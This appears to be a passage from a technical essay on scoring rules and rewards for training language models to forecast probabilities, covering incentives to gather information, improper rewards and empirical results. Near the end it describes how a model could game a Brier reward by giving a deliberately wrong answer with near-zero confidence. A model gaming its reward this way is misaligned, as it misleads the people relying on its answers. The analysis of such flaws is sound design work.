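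The size of a reward matters only relative to other rewards and penalties. If every question had a base rate of 1%, the designer could multiply all the rewards by 25. But if a training set mixes rare events with even bets, the even bets produce much larger advantages and dominate the updates. The reward may also include penalties for bad formatting or for using a search engine, and either can easily be larger than a gain of 0.0025.

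### Paying for effort

Economists have studied a version of this problem in which the forecaster must decide whether information is worth gathering. A proper score makes the forecaster report honestly, but the forecaster may still skip the research and honestly report the base rate.

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the scoring rule that gives a forecaster the strongest incentive to gather evidence. The forecaster starts with a known prior probability and can see one piece of evidence at a fixed cost. Payments must stay between 0 and 1, because otherwise the designer could strengthen the incentive without limit by scaling them up.

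An honest forecaster who believes q expects a payment of u(q). The gain from evidence is the average of u(q) over the beliefs it might lead to, minus u at the prior. For every proper rule, u is convex, or curved upwards like a bowl, so it never rises above the straight lines joining its height at the prior to its heights at 0 and 1. Replacing the curve with these lines therefore increases the expected payment for informed beliefs, or leaves it the same, without changing it at the prior. Li and colleagues show that the resulting rule can also stay within the payment limits, so the best rule has a V-shaped curve with its tip at the prior.

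Under this rule, the forecaster bets that the event is either more or less likely than the prior, at odds that give both sides the same expected score for someone with no evidence. With a prior of 50%, a correct guess scores 1 and a wrong guess scores 0. With a prior of 1%, "more likely" scores 1 if the event happens, and "less likely" scores 1/99 if it doesn't.

The relative difference from the Brier score is largest for weak evidence. Suppose the prior is 50%. If the evidence will move it to either 75% or 25%, the V-shaped rule gives a reward of 0.25 and the Brier score gives 0.0625. If the evidence will only move it to 51% or 49%, the rewards are 0.01 and 0.0001. The Brier score gives less because it rewards the square of the movement. Li and colleagues prove that when the best rule would give a reward of c, the Brier score may give as little as c². They also prove that no rule chosen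 without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32c².

For Finley's warnings, the V-shaped rule gives a reward of 0.0095, nearly four times the Brier score's. This is the base rate multiplied by 0.523, the score Peirce gave Finley in 1884. But the V-shaped rule cannot remove the limit on rare events. At a base rate of 1%, it gives 0.01 for perfect foresight, hardly more than the Brier score's 0.0099. At that base rate, no other proper rule with rewards between 0 and 1 can give more than 0.01.

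The V-shaped rule also has a serious drawback as a way to obtain probabilities, because an honest report only ties for best with every other report on the same side of the prior. In Liu and Saona's example with a prior of 50%, a forecaster who believes 0.75 gets the same score for reporting 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. Li and colleagues note that a slight change makes the rule strictly proper and keeps almost the same incentive for research, although the penalty for reporting 0.9 instead of 0.75 is then tiny.

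### Paying for each further step

Research usually involves more than one decision. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020) consider a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The forecaster must state the probability of heads on tomorrow's flip, and can flip the coin today as many times as they like at a cost of c per flip. After k heads in n flips, the best estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

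A V-shaped rule with its tip at 0.5 works badly here. After 15 heads in 20 flips, further flips are unlikely to change which side of 0.5 the estimate is on, so they earn almost nothing. The forecaster's current estimate is the prior for the next flip, so the expected payment has to curve wherever that estimate might be. Neyman and colleagues show that when the estimate is near p after n flips, one more flip adds about

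p(1 − p)R″(p) / (2n²)

to the expected payment, where R(p) is the expected payment for an honest report of p and R″ is its second derivative, which measures how sharply it curves. The forecaster stops when this gain falls below c, after about √(p(1 − p)R″(p)/(2c)) flips.

With the Brier score, R″ is 2 everywhere, so if flips are cheap enough for the approximation to hold, the forecaster flips a coin with a 50% chance of heads about five times as often as one with a 1% chance. With the log score, R″ is 1/(p(1 − p)), which cancels the factor p(1 − p), so the number of flips is the same for every coin. This is consistent with the log score's low limit for rare events, because the coin-flipper has to discover that heads are rare, while the climatologist already knows the base rate.

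Neyman and colleagues also find the rule that minimizes the forecaster's average error when each flip costs little. They scale every rule so that a perfect forecaster earns the same average amount and someone who never flips earns nothing. The error is about 3% larger than this minimum with the log score, 10% larger with the Brier score and 17% larger with the spherical score, another common proper rule. These differences are small, but raising payments also has little effect. Halving the error takes payments 16 times as large, and switching from the Brier score to the log score reduces the error about as much as raising Brier payments by a third.

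### Longer reasoning and search

A language model can acquire information by reasoning for longer or by searching. If the reward does not penalise this extra work, it favours the work whenever the score is expected to improve, even slightly. *AlphaBet* uses a reward with no such penalty. Its model searches a dated archive of news articles, reads some of them and gives a probability. The reward is the Brier score plus penalties for badly formatted answers and invalid tool calls.

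Ye and colleagues show that the model's expected loss exceeds that of an ideal forecaster who used the whole archive by the sum of an information gap and a reporting gap. Suppose the whole archive would support 0.9 for half the events and 0.1 for the rest, but the articles the model finds support only 0.7 and 0.3. The information gap is then 0.12 Brier points. If the model exaggerates and reports 0.8 and 0.2, it adds a reporting gap of 0.01. The reward favours both better searches, which can reduce the information gap, and better use of the same articles, which can reduce the reporting gap.

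Without a penalty for length, the theory doesn't predict how long a model will reason. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model with five strictly proper rules and no such penalty. Its answers averaged 363 tokens (short pieces of text) with the spherical score, 454 with the log score, 1,089 with the Brier score and 2,692 with a rule that puts most of its weight on probabilities near 0.5. The untrained model averaged 663. The model with the longest answers had the worst Brier score of the five, so its answers were not the most informative. Each rule had only one training run in this comparison, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

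Some designers penalize searching on purpose. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) trains a model that can process images and text, and multiplies the score for a correct answer by a factor between 0 and 1 if the model searched. This is meant to make the model search only when it needs to. If the factor were 0.9, a model with an 80% chance of being right would gain from searching only if the search raised that chance above 89%.

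A fixed penalty for each search can make the safe answer optimal for probability forecasts, even when the scoring rule is strictly proper. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 Brier points. For an even bet, a search is worthwhile if it typically moves the probability by more than 10 percentage points. For an event with a base rate of 1%, no search is worthwhile, because even perfect information improves the expected score by only 0.0099. The model would do best to report 0.01 every time, and that report would be honest and well calibrated. A designer can avoid this by reducing the penalty on such questions or by multiplying their scores by a constant fixed in advance, which leaves the honest report optimal.

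The V-shaped rule is harder to transfer. Its tip belongs at the probability the model would give before doing any extra work, which differs from question to question and is usually not the overall base rate. The designer could get this probability from a separate, frozen copy of the model. It should not come from the model being trained, which could then raise its score by changing the reported probability without learning anything about the question.

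The economic models also assume that the forecaster can calculate the expected gain before deciding whether to gather evidence. A training procedure has to estimate this gain from noisy outcomes. If the evidence moves a forecast from 50% to 90% or 10%, the average gain over a constant 0.5 under the Brier score exceeds its standard error after three questions. If the evidence moves it only to 51% or 49%, this takes about 10,000. The V-shaped rule makes the average gain from that weak evidence 100 times as large, but its rewards are about 70 times as noisy, so training would still need about 5,000 questions.

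## Which rewards push answers toward the base rate, or away from the truth?

A strictly proper score favours reporting the probability that the evidence supports, but many other reasonable-looking rewards do not. A reward favours the report with the highest expected reward, calculated for a forecaster who believes the event has probability q. Of the rewards below, only calibration error favours the base rate. Most of the others favour reports more extreme than the evidence supports.

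### Accuracy and absolute error

The simplest reward for a yes-or-no forecast is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the event has probability q, "yes" earns q on average and "no" earns 1 − q, so "yes" is the better answer only if q exceeds 0.5. With a base rate of 1%, the evidence has to multiply the odds by more than 99 to make "yes" the better answer. Finley's tornado warnings were right 28% of the time, so this reward would have taught a model with his knowledge never to predict a tornado.

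Weighting the two answers changes how likely "yes" must be before it is the better answer. If a correct "yes" earns a reward of 1 − π and a correct "no" earns π, where π is the base rate, "yes" is better whenever q exceeds π. Peirce's score weights Finley's warnings in the same proportion. But the model still gives the same answer when q is 28% as when it is 90%.

Asking for a probability doesn't help if the reward checks only whether it lies on the correct side of 0.5, because 0.01 and 0.49 then earn the same. Penalizing the absolute error, |p − y|, pushes forecasts to 0 or 1, as Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. Here p is the reported probability, y is the outcome (0 or 1), and q is the probability the forecaster believes. The expected penalty is q + p(1 − 2q), which is linear in p, so the best report is 0 if q is below 0.5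 and 1 if q is above it. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.3 and 0.30 for reporting 0.

Similar penalties still appear in work on language models. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, point out that one recent proposal penalizes the absolute gap between a model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy, and that this reward is not proper. Smoothing should make the problem milder. Expected absolute error is lowest when the model reports the median of the quantity its confidence is compared with. That median is 0 or 1 for a single outcome, but near the true rate for an average over many answers.

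### Calibration error alone

If a training procedure scores each batch of forecasts only by its expected calibration error (ECE), a model that always gives the base rate scores perfectly, apart from chance variation in the batch. An informed model does slightly worse, because each group of similar forecasts has its own chance gap between forecast and observed frequency, and gaps in opposite directions don't cancel when ECE is calculated. For example, in batches of 100 events, where 40 have a 60% chance and 60 have a 10% chance, honest forecasts of 0.6 and 0.1 have an average ECE of about 0.043, while a constant forecast of 0.3 has an average of about 0.031.

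The gap is much larger if the informed forecaster doesn't round. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider events whose probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who knows each probability and reports it exactly never repeats a number, so every forecast forms its own group and the ECE is at least 1/3. Always forecasting 0.5 gives an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Other calibration measures have the same weakness. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for all the measures they examined, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes.

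They then construct a measure that is truthful, meaning that honest reports minimize its expected value. It splits the forecasts at a random cutoff, sums the errors (forecast minus outcome) on each side, and squares each sum. It then adds the two squares, divides by T², where T is the number of forecasts, and averages over all cutoffs.

Even this measure gives a model little reason to become informed. If events are drawn at random from the 60% and 10% groups, honest forecasts have an expected error of 0.15/T and a constant forecast of 0.3 has 0.21/T. In a batch of 100, the difference is 0.0006, a hundredth of the difference in Brier score. Every calibration measure has this problem in large samples, because it must approach zero for every calibrated forecaster, including one who knows only the base rate. Truthfulness alone is also a weak requirement. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*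 (2024) notes that a measure that gives every forecaster a zero is perfectly truthful.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests training a model on a reward other than ECE while keeping its ECE from rising more than a set amount above a reference model's. Base-rate answers also satisfy this constraint, so the other reward has to provide any incentive to be informative.

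### Dividing by a reference score

Subtracting a reference score leaves the best report unchanged, but dividing by one may not. Suppose a designer turns the skill score into a reward for single events, with b as the baseline forecast:

1 − (p − y)²/(b − y)²

A forecaster with belief q then wants to minimize the expected ratio

q(1 − p)²/(1 − b)² + (1 − q)p²/b²

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

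p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) · b²/(1 − b)²

With a baseline of 0.1 and a belief of 0.3, the best report has odds of 3/7 × 1/81 = 1/189, or a probability of about 0.5%.

| Report | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it doesn't | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (the honest belief) | 0.40 | −8.00 | −5.48 |
| 0.1 (the baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0053 (the best report) | −0.22 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

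The forecaster has evidence that the event is three times as likely as usual, but would maximise the expected reward by calling it almost impossible. The reward divides the forecaster's squared error by the baseline's. When the event doesn't happen, the baseline's squared error is only 0.01, so the division multiplies the forecaster's error by 100. When the event does happen, the baseline's squared error is 0.81, so the division hardly changes the forecaster's error. A forecaster with no information beyond the 10% baseline would therefore do best by reporting 0.14%. Reporting 10% is optimal only for a forecaster who believes the event has a 90% chance. Reporting one's true belief is always optimal only if the baseline is 50%.

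In *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (1973), Murphy showed that two skill scores, one for individual forecasts and one for collections of forecasts, are both improper. The individual score can encourage a great deal of hedging (reporting something other than one's belief), while the collective score generally encourages only a little, and less as the collection grows. Murphy found the collective score approximately strictly proper for collections of 100 forecasts or more.

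Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that the usual skill score, 1 − BS/BS_ref, stays proper if the base rate in the reference comes from other data, because BS_ref is then a constant. But forecasters often take the base rate from the sample they are scoring. BS_ref is then ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the share of sampled events that happened, so the outcomes affect the denominator as well as the numerator.

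Suppose a forecaster believes that each of ten independent events has a 30% chance of happening. When one of them happens, ȳ usually moves closer to 0.5, which raises BS_ref and makes errors in that sample count for less. Errors therefore count slightly more when an event doesn't happen, so the best report for each event is 0.27 instead of 0.30. This figure excludes samples in which all ten outcomes agree, because BS_ref is then zero and the score is undefined. With 100 events, one outcome changes ȳ by only one percentage point, and the best report is 0.296.

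In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) repeat Murphy's warning in general form, stating that skill scores are usually improper even if they are based on a proper score. They also reject a 2004 claim that the Brier skill score is proper, because they say the claim rests on unjustified approximations.

The fault is negligible in an evaluation with a thousand questions, but training batches can be much smaller. Turtel and colleagues used batches of 32 questions. If the events had a base rate of 2%, more than half of such batches would contain no events, which would leave a skill score based on the batch's own base rate undefined. A designer who wants to divide should use a number fixed before any outcome is known, such as π(1 − π) from historical records. Subtracting the batch's own reference score is also harmless.

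A strictly proper score cannot give all uninformative forecasts the same expected value. If the base rate is 0.3, it must rank a constant forecast of 0.3 above a constant 0.5, although neither distinguishes one event from another. Meteorologists call a score equitable if it gives all constant forecasts the same expected value, as Peirce's score does for yes-or-no forecasts. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that equitability conflicts with properness for any score that averages over separate forecasts.

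### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Division can also cause problems during training, even if the reward is a proper score. The original version of group-relative training subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which depends on the outcome.

Suppose a model's answers to a question are evenly split between 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the event happens, their Brier rewards are −0.81, −0.64 and −0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.13. If it doesn't, the rewards are −0.01, −0.04 and −0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The differences between the rewards are about four times as large when the event happens. That imbalance makes 0.2 the best report for someone who believes 0.2, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it.

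Ye and colleagues work out that, with large groups, training moves the model towards the report that would be honest if its odds were q/(1 − q) · σ₀/σ₁. Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the reward when the event happens and when it doesn't. In the example, the evidence supports a probability of 0.2, but training pushes the model towards 0.06. As the model's answers fall, σ₀/σ₁ falls too, which lowers the target further. Bereket and Leskovec likewise find that the bias towards overconfident predictions becomes more extreme once the model is very overconfident. Ye and colleagues note that on questions with more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

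They tested this by training the same model with and without the division, using the Brier score as the reward in one pair of runs and the log score in the other. In both pairs, the division made both scores worse but did not significantly change the accuracy of the model's top answers. Most of the damage was in Murphy's reliability term, because the forecasts had become too sharp.

Turtel and colleagues leave out the division for this reason. They also drop the commonly used penalty for moving too far from a reference model. With that penalty, the best policy is a compromise between the answer the evidence supports and the reference model's answer.

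### A bonus for boldness

If the worry is that models stay too close to the base rate, an obvious fix is to pay them for leaving it. A designer could add a bonus to the negative Brier score:

−(p − y)² + λ(p − b)²

Here b is the base rate and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. The expected reward is highest at

p = (q − λb)/(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.2, a base rate of 0.3 and a belief of 0.5, the best report is (0.5 − 0.06)/0.8 = 0.55. Equivalently, p − b = (q − b)/(1 − λ), so the bonus multiplies every departure from the base rate by the same factor, here 1.25. A forecaster whose belief is 0.86 or more should report certainty. If λ is 1 or more, any evidence, however weak, makes an extreme report optimal.

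The bonus makes information more valuable. As long as the best reports stay between 0 and 1, the expected gain from evidence rises from Var(q) to Var(q)/(1 − λ), or by 25% in the example. Multiplying the plain Brier score by 1.25 gives the same increase but keeps the honest report optimal, while the bonus rewards exaggeration.

Rewarding boldness only when it points the right way still encourages exaggeration. A bonus of λ(p − b)(y − b) is positive when the forecast and the outcome lie on the same side of the base rate and negative when they lie on opposite sides. The best report is then q + λ(q − b)/2, or 0.52 in the example. The exaggeration is smaller, but the bonus is unnecessary because the proper score already rewards forecasters for moving away from the base rate when their evidence supports it.

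### Paying for resolution

A reward for only the resolution part of the Brier score would measure information directly, but it would not penalize a model for swapping "yes" and "no", because resolution depends only on how the forecasts group the events. If the 0.6/0.1 forecaster reported 0.4 and 0.9 instead, its resolution would stay the same, but its Brier score would rise from 0.15 to 0.55. Someone who took the swapped forecasts at face value would do much worse than by ignoring them.

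A model that knows only the base rate could also earn the maximum resolution, 0.21, by adding meaningless digits to its forecasts.

Subtracting reliability fixes both problems, because resolution minus reliability equals the uncertainty term, which the model can't affect, minus the Brier score. Resolution and reliability must have equal weights. The meaningless digits raise both by 0.21, so equal weights leave the reward unchanged. If resolution counted double, the digits would raise the reward by 0.21.

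Giving reliability extra weight has a drawback too, because it would push a model to merge its forecasts into a few values, including where the differences between them carried information. Even honest forecasts get a poor reliability estimate when few of them share a value. If the informed forecaster reported 100 slightly different numbers near 0.6 and 0.1, their measured reliability would be about 0.15 (lower is better), compared with about 0.003 if it reported only those two values.

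A reward based on AUROC would penalize the swap, but it would leave the level of the probabilities free.

### Rewards and diagnostics

For a fixed question, only the quantities in the first three rows of this table are safe as training rewards.

| Quantity | Best report for a forecaster with belief q | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Brier or log score | q | Reward |
| Either score minus a reference score | q | Reward |
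| Brier score divided by a number fixed in advance | q | Reward |
| Skill score with the sample's own base rate | Close to q in large samples | Diagnostic |
| Yes/no accuracy | "Yes" only if q is above 0.5 | Diagnostic |
| ECE | The base rate does at least as well as q | Diagnostic |
| Resolution | Any reports that keep the groups apart | Diagnostic |
| AUROC | Any reports in the right order | Diagnostic |
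| Absolute error | 0 or 1 | Neither |
| Skill score for single events | Odds of q/(1 − q) · b²/(1 − b)² | Neither |
| Brier score with a boldness bonus | b + (q − b)/(1 − λ), within 0 and 1 | Neither |

The diagnostics are useful because each measures one aspect of a forecaster that the Brier score combines with others. They become less useful if designers select for them. For instance, saving many versions of a model during training and keeping the one with the lowest ECE is a mild form of training on ECE.

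The first three rows also assume that the model cannot choose the event. If the model chooses an answer and then states its confidence, Tan and colleagues show that it can do well on the Brier score alone by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer removes this incentive, but only if the Brier penalty is not too large. If the penalty counts double, an honest answer with probability q of being right earns q − 2q(1 − q) on average. This is negative whenever q is below 0.5, so the model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state zero confidence, which earns 0.

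*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) reports a similar problem with calibration measures. A measure that is truthful for yes-or-no events stops being truthful when applied directly to the model's reported confidence on questions with several possible answers, but a corrected version is truthful.

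## Do forecasters trained on outcomes become more informative, or only better calibrated?

A model can lower its Brier score by matching its probabilities more closely to observed frequencies (calibration) or by getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones (discrimination). Training on outcomes rewards both, so a lower score after training doesn't show which improved. In the experiments so far, most of the improvement comes from better calibration, and part of that is learning how often events of this kind happen. In the studies that measured discrimination, it usually improved too, though by less.

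### Early experiments with news events

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 synthetic ones. Each question appeared once, in date order, with news headlines from before the forecast date. The test used about 3,300 later Polymarket questions, and the best system averaged seven forecasts for each.

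| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.214 | 0.118 |
| OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time | 0.197 | 0.090 |
| Model after training | 0.193 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.162 | 0.042 |

The trained model and the market were equally well calibrated, so nearly all of the market's 0.031 lead in score came from better separating events that happened from those that didn't. The trained model's score was statistically indistinguishable from o1's, although o1 was much worse calibrated. This suggests that o1 separated the events about as well, but its poor calibration worsened its score.

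The researchers also simulated buying or selling one share in each market where a model's forecast differed from the price by more than that model's ECE. The trained model would have made a profit of $127, compared with $92 for o1. Its forecasts were less accurate than the prices overall, but the profit suggests that they contained some information the prices lacked.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. The model was given only articles published before a cutoff date, and a separate language model, kept fixed during training, determined the outcomes from later articles. The reward was the log score. Training compared the rewards for four answers to each question, without dividing by the rewards' standard deviation. One test used 500 later questions of the same kind, and the other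 used 293 questions that people wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus.

On the Metaculus questions, training lowered the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.218 to 0.104. The trained model also beat an untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained 32B model lowered the Brier score only to 0.239.

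Neither study reports resolution or AUROC, but the ECE gives a lower bound on how much recalibration alone could have reduced the Brier score. If the forecasts in a bin are 10 percentage points too high on average, lowering them all by 10 points reduces that bin's Brier score by 0.1², or 0.01. ECE is the average size of these gaps across forecasts, and the average of the squared gaps is at least the square of the average gap, so correcting every bin in hindsight lowers the Brier score by at least ECE².

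| Test | Improvement in Brier score from training | Improvement available from recalibration, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model, Polymarket | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| 32B model, generated questions | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| 32B model, Metaculus | 0.068 | 0.047 |

In all three tests, recalibrating the untrained model could have produced about two-thirds of the improvement or more. The rest could have come from more informative forecasts or from further calibration. The bound on recalibration's share is somewhat too high, because chance gaps between forecasts and outcomes inflate the ECE in small samples. With 500 questions spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of around 0.05, so the trained model's 0.060 on the generated questions is close to the lowest value such a test is likely to show.

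### Five scoring rules compared

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues also measured discrimination. They trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding each version with a different strictly proper score. These were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two scores from the beta family, which lets the designer choose where errors matter most. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near 0.5. For testing, each version made five forecasts on each of 965 other questions.

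The test questions resolved to "yes" 28.5% of the time, so a constant forecast of 0.285 would have a Brier score of 0.285 × 0.715 = 0.204. The skill scores below use this score as their reference.

| Reward | Brier score | Skill | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.1861 | 9% | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 19% | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 19% | 0.057 | 0.751 |
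| Spherical | 0.1680 | 18% | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 18% | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 15% | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Training with the Brier score doubled the model's skill. The improvement in Brier score is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031). By the same bound as before, recalibrating the untrained model in hindsight would have raised its skill from 9% to at least 15%, so calibration accounts for more than half of the gain here too.

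The improvement in discrimination is smaller and less certain. AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.751 in the main run, but when Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier training with three random seeds, they got 0.733, 0.733 and 0.752. The mean of 0.740 is only 0.015 above the untrained model, and three runs with the log score had the same mean. This mean gain is also no larger than the gain from taking the median of five forecasts from the untrained model, which needs much less compute and raised AUROC to 0.742.

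### Bias, information and noise

Taking a median can't give a model new evidence, but it can raise AUROC by removing random variation between answers. To separate these effects, Turtel and colleagues used a method that Ville Satopää, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues published in 2021. It supposes that a hidden, normally distributed quantity decides each event, which happens if the quantity is above zero. The forecaster sees an imperfect signal of this quantity, and three numbers describe the signal:

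- Bias is how far the signal is too high or too low on average, which makes the forecasts too high or too low overall.
- Information is how strongly the signal varies with the hidden quantity.
- Noise is variation in the signal that has nothing to do with the event.

The method estimates these numbers from the forecasts and outcomes, then calculates how much each contributes to the difference in Brier score between two forecasters. The next table shows how much each change lowered the score, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score. Negative numbers mean the change made the score worse.

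| Reward | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

Lower bias contributed the most for every reward, though only barely for Beta(8,8). The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, which suggests that the untrained model had overestimated how often these events happen. A model could correct this by learning only that about 27% of the training questions resolved to "yes" and lowering all its forecasts. Knowing this base rate is useful, but it doesn't help the model distinguish events that will happen from those that won't.

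The information column measures what the worry about safe answers concerns, and it is positive for all five rewards. Information accounts for more than a third of the estimated improvement with the Brier score and about an eighth with the log score. A comparison of the three Brier runs with the three log runs showed the same pattern. The Brier-trained models had more information and more noise, which largely offset each other, so both groups had the same average AUROC.

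The difference matters when several forecasts can be made per question, because averaging them removes noise and keeps the information. In the main runs, taking the median of five forecasts raised the Brier-trained model's AUROC by 0.020, to 0.771, but raised the log-trained model's by only 0.011.

These percentages depend on the assumption about normal distributions, and the estimated total differs from the observed improvement by one or two percentage points. The results also come from one model and one set of questions, so they don't establish that models generally learn more from the Brier score than from the log score.

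### Judging biological hypotheses

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, split the Brier score into reliability and resolution. Their benchmark contains 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as "this drug makes this gene more active in this line of cancer cells", each tested in a real experiment. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that the held-out experiment supports the hypothesis.

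The hypotheses come from three domains: how drugs change gene activity, which genes cancer cells need in order to grow, and which genetic variants influence which human traits. Each domain is designed so that half of its hypotheses are true, so a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25.

Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and called them Ibis0. They trained two with reinforcement learning on the Brier score, one that reasons in text before answering and one that answers immediately. The third is a classifier that outputs a single number instead of text, and they trained it directly on the log score. For comparison, they tested two frontier models in July 2026 without further training.

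| Model | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | AUROC | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | – |
| Qwen3, answering at once | 0.334 | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.66 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.083 | 0.034 | 0.70 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.74 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0.200 |
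| Ibis0, answering at once | 0.193 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.77 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.73 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.82 | 0.171 |

The frontier models ranked the hypotheses well but scored worse than a forecaster who always says 0.5, because their probabilities were generally too low. This may reflect the base rates in the raw data rather than poor judgment about biology. Only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant change, and about 10% of gene tests find that the cells need the gene. A model that expected most such claims to be false would give probabilities that are too low on a benchmark where half of them are true. Telling the models to start from a probability of 0.5 improved their calibration modestly but worsened their ranking.

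Training lowered the Brier score of the version that answers immediately by 0.140. About 0.108 of that came from better reliability and 0.033 from better resolution, so roughly three-quarters of the improvement was in calibration. But resolution also more than doubled, from 0.025 to 0.058, and correcting the probability scale could not have done that.

The last column of the table confirms this. Igoe and colleagues recalibrated every model with Platt scaling, which multiplies a forecast's log-odds by one number and adds another. They fitted the two numbers on half of the hypotheses in a domain and applied them to the other half. After recalibration, the untrained Qwen3 that answers at once still trailed its trained counterpart by 0.040. The trained models lost most of their advantage over the frontier models. Recalibrated Opus 5 scored 0.200, close to the 0.192 of the Ibis0 version that answers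 at once and better than the Ibis0 version that reasons.

Igoe and colleagues also revealed the results one at a time and recorded how much each changed the model's forecast. If updates are the right size, the actual odds double when the stated odds double. Before training, Qwen3's updates were about eight times too large on a logarithmic scale. After training, they were close to the right size.

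The trained model that answers immediately also left its forecast unchanged after 68% of the new results. An informative forecaster should ignore weak evidence and respond to strong evidence, and most results in these tests are weak evidence (in the drug domain, 88% are inconclusive). This model's largest updates also followed the most relevant evidence more closely than those of the other Ibis0 versions, so the unchanged forecasts alone don't show that it retreated to safe answers.

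### What carries over to a new domain

To find out whether these gains generalize, Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two domains and tested it on the third. The table gives reliability (lower is better) and resolution (higher is better) in the domain left out of training.

| Domain left out | Reliability: untrained → trained on the other two | Resolution: untrained → trained on the other two | Resolution if trained on all three |
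|---|---|---|---|
| Drug responses | 0.128 → 0.021 | 0.015 → 0.018 | 0.047 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.085 → 0.035 | 0.049 → 0.049 | 0.086 |
| Genetic variants and traits | 0.116 → 0.055 | 0.012 → 0.005 | 0.105 |

Between 58% and 86% of the improvement in reliability carried over, but essentially none of the improvement in resolution did. In two of the three domains, the classifier still scored worse than always predicting 0.5.

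Even the calibration result may be less general than it looks. Half of the hypotheses are true in every domain, so a model that learned this in two domains would automatically be better calibrated in the third. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this balance may explain why the calibration transferred. A stronger test would use different base rates in training and testing.

Some of the resolution also depends on the choice of test questions. In the genetics domain, the fully trained classifier gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.73 before it received any evidence, and all 16 results together added only 0.05. Igoe and colleagues attribute this to variants that people tend to inherit together, which therefore have similar links to traits. The classifier could have learned about one variant in training and been tested on another that is usually inherited with it. Knowledge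 carried over in this way is real information about genetics, but it has little to do with weighing evidence.

### Choosing experiments

A forecaster that always gives the base rate is no help in choosing the next experiment, because its forecast would stay the same whatever the result. Igoe and colleagues therefore tested whether Ibis0's probabilities were useful for choosing experiments. They hid the results of 16 candidate experiments and let each method reveal one result at a time.

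For each candidate experiment, their method gets the classifier's forecast given a hypothetical supportive result and a hypothetical unsupportive one, then picks the experiment with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. The first experiment chosen this way reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits on average, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A random choice gave 0.023 bits. Having a frontier model name the most useful experiment directly gave 0.062 bits at best, so the new method was 2.5 times as efficient.

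That figure probably overstates the benefit of better forecasts, because the classifier that chose the experiments also measured the reduction in uncertainty, so the method was optimizing the same quantity used to evaluate it. When measured by the probability assigned to the correct answer, the method needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice but only slightly outperformed Opus 5. Ibis0's probabilities helped only as inputs to an explicit calculation, and it did no better than the other models when asked to name an experiment directly.

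### When single outcomes are too noisy

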